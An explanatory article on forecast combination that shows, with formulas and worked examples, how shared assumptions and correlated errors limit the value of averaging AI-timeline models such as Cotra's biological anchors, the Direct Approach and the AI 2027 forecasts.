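# Shared assumptions in AI forecasts that are built from other forecasts

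## What is an integrated forecast, and how does it inherit assumptions?

An integrated forecast is a forecast whose inputs include the outputs of earlier models, surveys or forecasts. Economists and epidemiologists make forecasts this way, as do many people who forecast when advanced AI will arrive. An AI forecaster might take the growth rate of computing power from one research group and an estimate of how much computing power advanced AI needs from another, check the result against a survey of researchers and the latest number on a forecasting platform, and publish a date based on all four. Each model, dataset, survey or platform she uses is a source. An assumption she adopts from a source, knowingly or not, is an inherited assumption. If two of her sources rest on the same assumption, they give her less evidence than two independent sources would.

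Most of these forecasts predict when one of two milestones will be reached. In a 2024 survey of predictions, the research group Convergence Analysis loosely defined the first, transformative AI (TAI), as AI capable of changing society at least as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The second, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Forecasters define both terms differently, so a predicted date means little without the forecaster's definition.

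### Parallel and serial combination

Parallel combination pools several estimates of the same quantity. The standard example is a 1906 competition to guess the weight of an ox. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) describe in *Forecast combinations* how the Victorian scientist Francis Galton visited the competition and found that the median of 787 guesses was within nine pounds of the true weight. Some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled.

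Serial combination feeds one estimate into the next. For example, a caterer pricing a wedding estimates the number of guests, then multiplies by the amount of food each will eat and by the price of the food. If she undercounts the guests by a fifth, her total will be a fifth too low even if her other estimates are right, because the later steps don't correct the guest count.

AI forecasters use both chains and parallel pools. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, has used each. Its *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is a chain of four parts: the computation that transformative AI would require, progress in algorithms, investment, and the availability and cost of computing power. In a 2023 review, its staff pooled whole forecasts in parallel. They weighted five models and five judgment-based forecasts, then combined each group separately. The models gave a median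 of 2089 and the judgments a median of 2045. The review also used different pooling rules (formulas that combine several probability distributions into one) for the two groups, and warned that the combined dates are sensitive to that choice. Many integrated forecasts mix the two forms by averaging the results of several chains.

### Distributions, medians and errors

A probability distribution over dates divides 100% among the years in which something might happen, usually with some left over for "never". In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with a reputation for expecting transformative AI soon. It puts 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on everything later. The median, the date with half the probability on either side, falls in the next term, because the current term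 has less than half the probability and the two terms together have 63%. Reporting only the median leaves out the 24% on everything after the third term.

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of the outcomes from their average. It suits symmetrical distributions, but forecast distributions for AI dates are seldom symmetrical. In Epoch AI's summary of the forecasting platform Metaculus as of October 2022, the median for AGI was 2039, the 10% point was 2025 and the 90% point was 2193. The 10% point was therefore 14 years before the median, while the 90% point was 154 years after it. Forecasters in this field tend to report percentiles because of this kind of asymmetry.

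A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance happen. Checking this takes many resolved questions, and the first AGI will arrive once at most, so people judge AGI forecasts by the forecasters' record on other questions. Epoch AI noted that Metaculus had done well in general, but that its accuracy on long-range AI questions remained unclear.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The error correlation, written ρ, measures how far two sources miss in the same direction. When ρ is 1, their errors rise and fall together. When it is 0, knowing one error doesn't help predict the other. When it is negative, the sources tend to miss on opposite sides of the truth, so averaging them cancels some of the error. Wang and colleagues say that negative error correlation is rare in practice because forecasters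 usually work from overlapping information with similar methods.

Suppose someone sets all ten clocks in a house by a church clock that is five minutes slow, and each clock then drifts a little in its own way. Averaging the ten removes most of the drift, which is separate error, the part of a source's error that is its own. The average still includes the five-minute delay, which is shared error, the part that several sources have in common. Adding more clocks set by the same church clock would not reduce it. The effective number of sources is the number of independent sources that would be as informative as the dependent ones at hand. For these ten clocks, it may be barely more than one.

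### Why disagreement is not uncertainty

The spread between sources can understate how uncertain a forecaster should be. Economists have tested this using the few surveys that ask each respondent for both a single best guess and a probability distribution around it. In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, Zarnowitz and Lambros (1987) used one such American survey of inflation and output. They found that the spread of the best guesses tended to understate uncertainty, which they defined as the width of the individual distributions. The working-paper version (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1983) reports this problem particularly at short horizons.

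European data support the same conclusion. Liberty Street Economics' *What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (2015), a post by economists at the New York Fed, examined one-year-ahead inflation forecasts for the euro area from 1999 to 2013. Respondents' average uncertainty drifted upwards from mid-2007 and stayed nearly 50% above its pre-crisis level. Disagreement spiked during the financial crisis, then returned to roughly its earlier level. Over the whole period, the correlation between disagreement and uncertainty was essentially zero. A reader objected that disagreement seemed to track uncertainty rather well in American data from the following decade. The economists had not calculated their own measures for those years, but they replied that the American survey's design causes some of this shared movement, because its forecast horizon shortens as the year goes on and both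 measures fall with it.

The spread among forecasts has some value, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy. Forecasters who have all read the same report will tend to agree even if the report is wrong. Wide disagreement can also mislead. The medians of the five models in Epoch AI's review ranged from 2052 to beyond 3000, and some of that gap may exist because the models predict the dates of slightly different events.

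### Four routes of inheritance

Forecasters can inherit an assumption by working from the same data. A flaw in the dataset affects all their forecasts, even if each forecaster does her own analysis. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, points out that shared information can bias the average of even a large and skilled crowd, through a kind of double counting. Suppose ten judges have read the same report, each has also made one private observation, and each averages the two. In the mean of their ten estimates, the report gets half the weight and each private observation gets a twentieth. Someone who had all eleven pieces of evidence, and thought them independent and equally reliable, would give each an eleventh. *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* describes the general result that a simple average overemphasises what the judges share at the expense of what each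 knows privately.

Copying a parameter value is a cruder way to inherit an assumption, because the forecaster takes over a finished number. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on an influential 2020 forecast, traces that forecast's rate of algorithmic progress mainly to one paper, which had tested six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019. Ajeya Cotra, who built the forecast, wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that readers might well want to change the figure. A forecaster who copies only the number leaves out this kind of warning.

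Forecasters can inherit a model's structure even if they change every number in it. Convergence Analysis found that many AI forecasts assume the scaling hypothesis, which holds that present methods will reach transformative AI mainly through more computing power. Forecasters who accept it can estimate how much computing power would be enough, and then how long developers will need to get it. Two forecasters can disagree about both estimates and still both be wrong if computing power turns out not to be what was missing. Forecasters can also inherit smaller structural choices. One model in Epoch AI's review treats the arrival dates of its components as independent, although fast progress on one would probably speed up another, and anyone who reruns that model with their own figures keeps this assumption. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* gives a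 sample statement from a person who has put their own numbers into an existing framework after 30 minutes of reflection and does not know whether they accept its assumptions.

Finally, the sources may go back to the same people, or to people who have read the same things. Epoch AI's review lists Cotra's model among the models and her personal forecast, which she derived from that model, among the judgments. Holden Karnofsky's forecast, also listed as a judgment, draws on several of the listed models. Selection can have the same effect even when no one copies anyone. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* observes that the forecasters on Metaculus seem to be people with an unusual interest in AI. Convergence Analysis urges some caution about the similarity of recent dates because of information cascades, in which people adopt an estimate because others hold it and each adoption then looks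 like new support. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* tries to avoid contributing to such a cascade by publishing probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to anyone. He admits that he cannot fully separate his independent views from other people's, since he formed his views by talking to a wide range of people.

The popularity of an inherited assumption, such as a growth rate, is weak evidence that it is correct. The assumption may still be correct, and if it is, its popularity does no harm.

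### Three models and one growth rate

The following invented example shows how inheriting assumptions affects an average. It uses the term "effective compute", which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given level of ability, the same chips supply twice as much effective compute. Forecasters measure effective compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

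Three teams separately estimate how much more effective compute developers need to reach some milestone, and arrive at gaps of 4, 6 and 8 orders of magnitude. Each team turns its gap into a date by dividing it by the yearly growth of effective compute. All three take that growth figure, 1 order of magnitude a year, from the same source.

| | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Years if growth is 1 order a year | Years if growth is 0.5 orders a year |
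|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Model B | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Model C | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The average is 6 years, and the three answers have a standard deviation of 2. If growth is actually 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the average should have been 12. The error is three times the standard deviation, and even the longest forecast is 4 years short of the corrected average. The spread from 4 to 8 years reflected the teams' disagreement about the gap. It did not reflect any uncertainty about the growth rate, because all three teams assumed the same one.

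More models of the same kind would not have helped. If a hundred teams had produced gaps scattered around 6 in the same way, the average would still have been about 6 years. A statistician who assumed the teams were independent would have reported a standard error of about 0.2 years, down from more than 1 with three teams, even though the average was 6 years out. One team with its own measurement of growth would have helped more. If the team behind Model B had measured 0.5 for itself, its answer would have been 12 and the average of the three would have been 8. That is still wrong, but the answers would have ranged from 4 to 12, and somebody would probably have asked why they differed so much.

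Something similar happened in the opposite direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, the 2020 forecast and a 2023 successor both projected that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (0.56 orders of magnitude), but later data put growth at 10.7-fold (1.03 orders of magnitude). A gap of 6 orders of magnitude takes nearly 11 years to close at the slower rate and just under 6 at the faster one. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues instead that the serious error was in the estimate of how much computing power AGI requires, which would mean the forecast got the size of the gap wrong rather than the growth rate.

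Averaging helped somewhat in the invented case. If the true gap is 6 orders, the teams that said 4 and 8 missed in opposite directions and their errors cancelled, as they did in the guesses about the ox. Within each chain, though, errors multiply. If the true gap had been 9 orders and growth 0.5 orders a year, the wait would have been 18 years, three times the published figure, because the gap was 1.5 times the estimate and growth was half the estimate. The agreement on 1 order a year also hid the largest error. For any real set of related sources, one has to ask whether combining them mainly diversifies error, compounds it, or hides it.

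## When does combining sources reduce uncertainty, and when does it add to it?

The three invented teams shared one error completely because they took their growth figure from the same source. Real sources usually share only part of their error. The effect of that shared part depends on how the forecaster combines her sources. If she averages them, shared error limits how much the averaging reduces uncertainty. If she multiplies them, it makes the result less certain, and if she subtracts one from another, it can make the result more certain. These effects follow from the rule for the variance of a sum, where variance is the square of the standard deviation.

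### Averaging equally good sources

Suppose n sources estimate the date of the same event. No source is systematically early or late, each source's error has standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two sources have correlation ρ. The error of the average estimate is the average of the n errors.

The variance of that sum has two ingredients. Each source contributes its own variance, σ², and there are n of these. Each source paired with each other source contributes a covariance, ρσ², and there are n(n − 1) of these. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n²:

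variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Only the second term in the last bracket shrinks as n grows. If ρ is positive, we can think of ρσ² as the variance of the shared error and (1 − ρ)σ² as the variance of each source's separate error.

If five sources each have an error with a standard deviation of 10 years, and the errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 4.5 years. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, the standard deviation of the average's error is 8.2 years. Averaging a hundred such sources would reduce it to 7.8 years, and no number of them would bring it below 7.7.

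The effective number of sources comes from the same formula. The average of k independent sources has a variance of σ²/k, so one sets this equal to the variance above and solves for k:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the five sources, the effective number is 1.5. As n grows, it approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 when ρ is 0.6. Averaging two independent sources of the same quality would therefore give a standard deviation of 7.1 years, lower than averaging any number of these sources could.

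| Error correlation (ρ) | 2 sources | 5 sources | 20 sources | 100 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Negative correlation would reduce uncertainty more than independence, but the sources in a large group can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. Variance cannot fall below zero, so five sources cannot all have pairwise correlations below −0.25.

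Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the first few sources. Averaging n sources removes 1 − 1/n of the variance that averaging could ever remove. Two sources remove half of it and five remove four-fifths, whatever the value of ρ. Investors see the same pattern when they spread money over more shares. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2025) treats groups of forecasters in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters as portfolios to see how quickly the benefits of diversification arrive and when they run out.

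These formulas assume that all the sources are alike. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, considered a more general case, in which a decision maker combines probability distributions from several sources into a single consensus distribution. Winkler's model allows for dependence between the sources and gives manageable results if the errors are normal (follow a bell curve). Winkler found the consensus to be "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". For the five sources, a 90% interval extends 7.4 years either side of the average if the errors are independent, and 13.6 years if ρ = 0.6.

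Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They derived upper bounds on the precision (the inverse of the variance) that such a set can reach, and called these bounds "remarkably low". They also found that the value of each further source to a decision maker can fall very quickly, and that even an unlimited supply can be worth considerably less than knowing the answer. A government that consulted every forecaster in the example above would still face a typical error of 7.7 years.

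Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) called the result surprising in the subtitle of *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* and explained it with the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of distance that takes correlation into account. As a rough illustration, suppose a forecaster wants to tell whether an event will happen in 2040 or 2045. If the later date is right, she should expect all her sources to give later dates. But sources with highly correlated errors often err in the same direction, so a joint shift of five years is weak evidence about which date is right. If their errors were independent, a joint shift would be hard to explain as a mistake. *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* analyzes how many independent experts a dependent group is equivalent to, and finds an exact number in some cases but only a bound in others. It suggests training experts so that their opinions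 are relatively independent, or else using a method that models the dependence.

An independent source can be very valuable even if it is not very accurate. Adding a sixth source with the same ρ of 0.6 to the original five lowers the standard deviation of the average by less than a tenth of a year. Adding an equally accurate source with independent errors lowers it from 8.2 to 7.1 years in a simple average, and to 6.4 years with the best weights. Even an independent source with twice the typical error, 20 years, lowers the standard deviation to 7.6 years if it gets a weight of about 15%. That is slightly better than adding an unlimited number of sources like the first five.

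*Optimal Forecasting Groups* analyses groups made up of several types of forecaster, where people of the same type have more similar errors than people of different types. The most accurate type should be in the majority in a small group, while the type whose members' errors covary least should dominate in a large one. Suppose one type has σ = 10 years and ρ = 0.6, and another has σ = 14 years and ρ = 0.2. With five forecasters, the average forecast has a σ of 8.2 years for the first type and 8.4 for the second. With ten, the less accurate type does better, at 7.4 years compared with 8.0.

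### Negative weights for worse sources

Averaging can also increase uncertainty. Suppose the errors of two sources have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation (ρ) of 0.8. The error of their simple average has a standard deviation of 1.43, so the forecaster would do better to use the first source alone. This is true even if the errors are independent, in which case the average has a standard deviation of 1.12.

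She could weight them unequally instead. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, start from a formula that Bates and Granger derived in 1969 for the weights that minimise the variance. If source 1 is the better one, its weight is:

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) = (4 − 1.6) / (1 + 4 − 3.2) = 1.33

The weights must add up to 1, so the better source gets 1.33 and the worse one gets −0.33. If the better source gives 2040 and the worse one 2046, the best combination is 2038, which is earlier than both.

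The worse source gets a negative weight because the two sources' errors are so closely correlated. They usually miss on the same side, and the worse one usually misses by more. If the worse source gives the later date, both dates are probably too late, and the gap between them indicates by how much. With these figures, the better source's expected error is a third of the six-year gap, so the forecaster should move that source's date two years earlier. Radchenko and colleagues describe the negative weight as correcting a joint over- or underestimate.

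The worse source has zero weight and adds nothing when ρ equals the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, here 0.5. Above that ratio, its weight is negative, and increasing ρ reduces the variance of the best combination. That variance is 0.8 when ρ is 0, 1 when ρ is 0.5, and 0.8 again when ρ is 0.8. In theory, a strong correlation can therefore be as good as none, provided that the forecaster knows exactly how strong it is.

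In practice she seldom does. Suppose she uses weights of 1.33 and −0.33 because she believes that ρ is 0.8, but it is really 0.5. The standard deviation of her combination is then 1.15, and she would have done better to use the first source alone. With these weights, the same holds whenever the true ρ is below about 0.69. The weights are even less stable when the sources are about equally good and highly correlated, as forecasts that inherit the same assumptions are likely to be. With ρ = 0.95 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the first source gets a weight of 1.38. If the second standard deviation is 0.9 instead, the first source gets −0.45, so a small change in one estimate reverses which source gets the negative weight.

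Statisticians have found this fragility in real forecasts too. Clemen and Winkler (1986) warned that estimates of the variances and covariances can be quite unstable without large data sets, particularly when correlations are high, as they often seem to be in economics. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, observed that weights meant to reflect accuracy and dependence tend to do poorly in practice, and named this instability as an important cause. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, offered a theoretical explanation. The usual proofs treat the weights as fixed, but estimating them from data adds error to the combined forecast.

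Negative weights have had some success where forecasters have a long record. Radchenko and colleagues tested them on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, using the data to set how far below zero a weight could go. Their forecasts improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) found that estimated weights often regain their advantage over a simple average once one corrects for errors in the combined forecast that persist from one period to the next. Both methods rely on a series of past errors, which nobody has for the arrival of AGI. Where the history is short, Wang and colleagues recommend a simple average or weights that ignore the covariances between forecast errors.

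### Multiplying and subtracting

In a chain, the forecaster multiplies. She might estimate the effective compute available to a developer as spending, times the computation each dollar buys, times the gain from better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale multiplication becomes addition, so the errors, measured in orders of magnitude, add up. The variance of the total is the same sum as before, without the division by n²:

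variance of the total = nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Suppose she has three factors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of 3. The total uncertainty depends on the correlation between their errors as follows.

| Correlation between the factors' errors | Standard deviation of the total (orders of magnitude) | 90% interval, either side of the central estimate |
|---|---|---|
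| 0 | 0.87 | a factor of 27 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | a factor of about 100 |
| 1 | 1.5 | a factor of about 290 |

When a forecast multiplies several estimates, the product is less certain than any of its factors, even if their errors are independent. A forecaster therefore can't treat each added estimate as further confirmation. Breaking a problem into parts can still be worthwhile, since a direct guess at the total might have been less accurate.

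These factors could plausibly be positively correlated. If enthusiasm for AI lasts longer than she expects, developers will probably spend more, chipmakers will expand and more researchers will work on algorithms, so all three of her estimates will be too low. A forecaster who draws from each factor's range independently, as simple simulations do, leaves out this correlation. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a standard deviation of 0.87 orders of magnitude translates to 1.7 years in the final date, while one of 1.5 orders of magnitude translates to 3 years. Negative correlation would reduce the uncertainty because some of the errors would cancel, as could happen if companies responded to slow progress in algorithms by buying more chips.

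Subtraction reverses the sign. The gap that a developer has to close is the compute required minus the compute available, again in orders of magnitude:

variance of the gap = σ_R² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Rσ_A

Here R is the compute required and A is the compute available. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.71 when their errors are independent, 0.5 when the correlation between the errors (ρ) is 0.5, and zero when ρ = 1.

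Suppose a forecaster thinks that a milestone needs 1,000 times the training compute of today's largest model, but she overestimates how much compute that model used by a factor of three. Her figures for the compute required and the compute available are then both three times too high, but the gap between them is still a factor of 1,000. The shared assumption does no harm here, and replacing one of her figures with an independent estimate could make the gap less accurate. The errors cancel only partly if one quantity is much less certain than the other. If the standard deviations on a log scale are 1 for the compute required and 0.5 for the compute available, the gap still has a standard deviation of 0.5 even when the two are perfectly correlated.

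A shared assumption can also push the two estimates in opposite directions. A forecaster who is too pessimistic about algorithms will overestimate the physical computation required, because better algorithms reduce it. If she also expects disappointing progress to deter investors, she will underestimate the computation available. Her errors are then negatively correlated, and at ρ = −0.5 the standard deviation of the gap is 0.87, compared with 0.71 for independent errors.

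The same applies to the last step, where she divides the gap by yearly growth, because division is subtraction on a logarithmic scale. Someone who thinks AI progress is easy may put the gap too low and growth too high, and both mistakes make the forecast date too early. So we can only tell whether an inherited assumption adds error or cancels it by following it through every step where it enters the calculation.

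### Averaging several chains

Many integrated forecasts average the results of several chains, so they use both kinds of formula. Suppose five teams each multiply three factors with independent errors and standard deviations of 0.5 orders of magnitude. Each team's result has a standard deviation of 0.87 orders of magnitude. If every team estimates every factor for itself, the average of the five results has a standard deviation of 0.39.

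If all five teams take one factor from the same source, the error correlation between any two chains is one third, because that factor accounts for a third of each chain's variance. The average then has a standard deviation of 0.59, about the same as the average of 2.1 independent chains. If the teams share two of the three factors, the correlation is two thirds and the standard deviation is 0.74. If they share all three, the standard deviation is 0.87, the same as for a single chain.

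In this simple case, ρ is the proportion of each chain's variance that comes from shared inputs. Counting the shared assumptions can mislead, because some contribute more variance than others. If the teams share only one factor, but its standard deviation is 1 instead of 0.5, it supplies two thirds of the variance, as much as two shared factors with standard deviations of 0.5 would. Five models can disagree about a dozen minor inputs and still provide little more information than one model if most of the uncertainty lies in an input they all copied.

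### What the spread between sources leaves out

By the same algebra, the spread between sources can understate a forecaster's uncertainty. When she subtracts the date in one of the original five sources from the date in another, any error they share cancels. The expected variance between the sources is (1 − ρ)σ², which contains only their separate error.

With σ = 10 years and ρ = 0.6, the spread between the sources is about 6.3 years. This spread does not include the shared error, which has a standard deviation of 7.7 years. If she assumes the sources are independent, she will divide 6.3 by the square root of 5 and report a standard error of 2.8 years, when the right figure is 8.2. Her 90% interval would then contain the true date only about 43% of the time.

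The problem gets worse as the correlation rises. The following figures are for five sources that each have a standard deviation of 10 years.

| Error correlation (ρ) | Expected spread between sources (years) | Standard error if one assumes independence (years) | True standard deviation of the average (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| 0.6 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
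| 0.9 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 9.6 |

As the sources share more of their error, their average gets less accurate, but the forecaster has more reason to feel sure of it. Combining sources then only appears to reduce uncertainty.

Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng described the missing component for economic forecasts in 2010. They split forecast errors into a common part and an individual part, and showed that the uncertainty of a typical forecast is the disagreement among forecasters plus the variance of the shocks common to them all. In the example, each source's uncertainty is 10 years, or 100 when squared. Disagreement accounts for 40 of that (6.3 squared) and the common part for 60 (7.7 squared). *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity* (Lahiri, Peng and Sheng, 2021) examines the uncertainty of the combined forecast and adds tests of whether the forecasters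 in a panel are alike, as the figures here assume.

A spread of 6.3 years is compatible with a shared error of 7.7 years, 30 years or zero. Adding more sources of the same kind would make the estimate of the spread more precise but would not help estimate the shared error. Economists can estimate this error afterwards by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but nobody can yet do that for AGI.

Adding a source can increase disagreement and still make the average more accurate. If the forecaster adds the equally accurate, independent sixth source, the expected spread rises from 6.3 to 7.7 years, because that source doesn't share the others' error and so tends to be further from them. But the true standard deviation of the average falls from 8.2 to 7.1 years. If she judged the combination by how well its sources agreed, she would leave out the one that improved it most.

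The effect of a correlation therefore depends on its sign and on the calculation that the sources go into:

| Structure | Positive error correlation | Negative error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of equally good estimates | Reduces uncertainty less than independence would | Reduces it more |
| Product of several factors | Adds to uncertainty | Cancels some of it |
| Difference or quotient of two quantities | Cancels some uncertainty | Adds to it |
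| Spread between estimates, used as a measure of uncertainty | Understates uncertainty | Overstates it |

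## Which compute and scaling assumptions do AI forecasts share?

Most quantitative forecasts of advanced AI use roughly the same calculation. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires, then projects spending, computation per dollar and algorithmic progress to work out when a developer will have that much. How much a shared assumption matters depends on where it enters this calculation.

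The calculation also needs an assumption about what kind of work a system trained with a given amount of effective compute could do. This assumption is easy to miss because it is seldom expressed as a number. Many forecasters base it on the scaling hypothesis. Convergence Analysis' survey *Timelines to Transformative AI* identifies that hypothesis as the basis of both quantitative models it examines in detail, Ajeya Cotra's and Epoch AI's. The survey's author finds it plausible that the hypothesis will continue to hold, and counts this in favour of shorter timelines, but warns against overconfidence.

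### Where six models got their parts

The forecasts from models built before 2025 are now out of date, but later forecasters built on those models. Cotra's biological anchors report (2020) estimated the computation requirement by analogy with nature. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and another was the computation that all animal nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) used scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a language model's training computation and its errors in predicting text. It estimated how much training a model would need before a reader could no longer tell long passages of its writing from a person's. The two estimates rest on different evidence, but both models turn the requirement into a date in much the same way.

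Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) took its central estimate of the compute requirement from Cotra's anchors. Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up progress in chips and algorithms, so their growth rates are no longer fixed. GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, includes a similar feedback loop in a model of the whole economy. Effective compute determines what share of work AI can do, and the profits from automation determine how much more people invest.

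*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the widely read April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. It states the requirement differently, mostly as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The research organisation METR measures time horizons by giving AI systems software tasks that people have already been timed on. In December 2025 the group behind *AI 2027* replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which keeps the time horizon but ties its growth to effective compute.

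| Model | What the milestone requires | Growth in physical computation | Algorithmic progress | Link from computation to ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors (2020) | Computation, estimated from brains and evolution | Cotra's projections of spending and prices | Mainly one paper on image recognition | Present methods succeed once they have enough computation |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Computation, estimated from scaling laws | Trends in spending and hardware | A projected trend | Fewer prediction errors mean longer passages of human-like text |
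| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Computation, from Cotra's anchors | Rises as AI automates work | Rises as AI automates research | More effective compute lets AI do more tasks |
| GATE (2025) | Computation, as a threshold for automation | Follows from investment inside the model | Follows from research inside the model | More effective compute lets AI do more tasks |
| Lifland and Jurkovic (April 2025) | A time horizon, chosen by judgment | Slows by half from 2029 | Half of all progress in 2024, then sped up by AI | METR's trend |
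| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | A time horizon, plus an optional further gap | Projected separately | Depends on research effort, including AI's | Time horizon rises with effective compute |

Davidson takes the estimate of the requirement from Cotra, but later forecasts in this line, including *AI 2027*, don't use it. A mistake in the estimate would therefore undermine only Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts. The assumptions in the last column have changed less. All six models assume that ability rises with effective compute, or with time while effective compute is growing, and that present methods lack nothing essential. Averaging the models would therefore reduce error about the size of the requirement a good deal, but would do very little to reduce error about how ability depends on compute.

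### One figure for the brain

Cotra's six anchors all draw on the same estimate of the brain's computing power. It comes from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith, who thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, but also considered figures a hundred times lower or higher plausible. Multiplying this rate by about a billion seconds, or 32 years, gives 10²⁴ operations for the human lifetime anchor. Four other anchors use the figure to set how large an AI model has to be. The evolutionary anchor applies the same kind of conversion, from nerve cells to operations, to the brains of our ancestors.

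If the brain performs ten times as many operations as Cotra assumed, her lifetime anchor is ten times too low. The other anchors are also too low, some by more than that, because a larger model also needs more training data. Weighting the anchors differently can't remove this error. Cotra gave each anchor a probability of being the right analogy, rather than averaging them as six measurements of one number, so a wrong brain figure shifts the whole distribution without making it look any wider.

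The brain figure appears throughout the model, but the choice of anchor contributes far more of the uncertainty because the anchors differ so much in other ways. They run from about 10²⁴ operations for the lifetime anchor to about 10⁴¹ for the evolutionary one, a gap of seventeen orders of magnitude, compared with four for Carlsmith's range for the brain figure.

Convergence Analysis reports that Cotra's personal forecast closely matched the model's in 2020, but that by 2022 she had moved it substantially earlier, to a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 50% by 2040. The Astral Codex Ten retrospective and its critic disagree about whether the model's error came from her figure for algorithmic progress or her estimate of the requirement.

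Who is right matters to anyone who borrowed from Cotra. A forecaster who used her requirement but made a new measurement of algorithmic progress would have inherited the error in her requirement but not the one in her growth rate. A forecaster who used her growth rate with the Direct Approach's requirement would have done the reverse. Davidson's model may also have had serious problems. The *AI 2027* forecasters think some of its key parameters were far off, and that correcting them would move its median for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030.

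### Two methods, one trend

Lifland and Jurkovic offered two methods of forecasting when a superhuman coder will arrive. The first extends METR's trend until it reaches the time horizon they think such a coder needs. The second estimates when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to close a series of gaps between the benchmark and real work. Lifland's medians were 2027 by the first method and 2028 by the second, and Jurkovic's were 2027 by both.

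If these were independent methods, such close agreement would be encouraging. But they have many inputs in common:

| Input | First method: extend the time horizon | Second method: benchmark and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 4.5 months (80% interval 2.5 to 9), from METR's data | Starts from the same estimate, then shortened by judgment |
| Chance that doublings get faster on their own | 45% (Lifland), 40% (Jurkovic) | The same |
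| Speed-up of algorithmic progress by the time of the milestone | 8.5-fold (Lifland), 5.5-fold (Jurkovic) | The same |
| Time to make the system fast and cheap enough | 4 months, reduced from the second method's figure | 6.9 months (Lifland), 6 months (Jurkovic) |
| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 0.25 to 6 months | The same |

METR also made RE-Bench, so it is not a fully separate source of evidence, and it influences the result less than the method's name suggests. The forecasters fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which projected that AI would match the best humans in 2026, but they then set the dates in the simulation by judgment. Jurkovic's 80% interval ended in November 2026 and Lifland's in January 2031.

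METR's trend also determines much of the time allotted to the seven gaps in Lifland's version of the second method. Lifland's central estimates for the gaps add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 rate of progress. The time-horizon gap accounts for 18 of these months, and Lifland partly derived another three, for handling large codebases, from the same trend. Lifland's estimate for speed and cost draws on Epoch AI's data on falling prices, as do the other forecasters' estimates.

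The simulation does account for dependence between the gaps. If one gap is hard for a system to cross, the others probably will be too, so the simulation draws the gap sizes with a correlation of 0.7. With that correlation, the total of six equally uncertain gaps has a standard deviation about 2.1 times as large as it would if the gaps were independent. However, this correlation is between steps of one method and does not measure how correlated the two methods' errors are.

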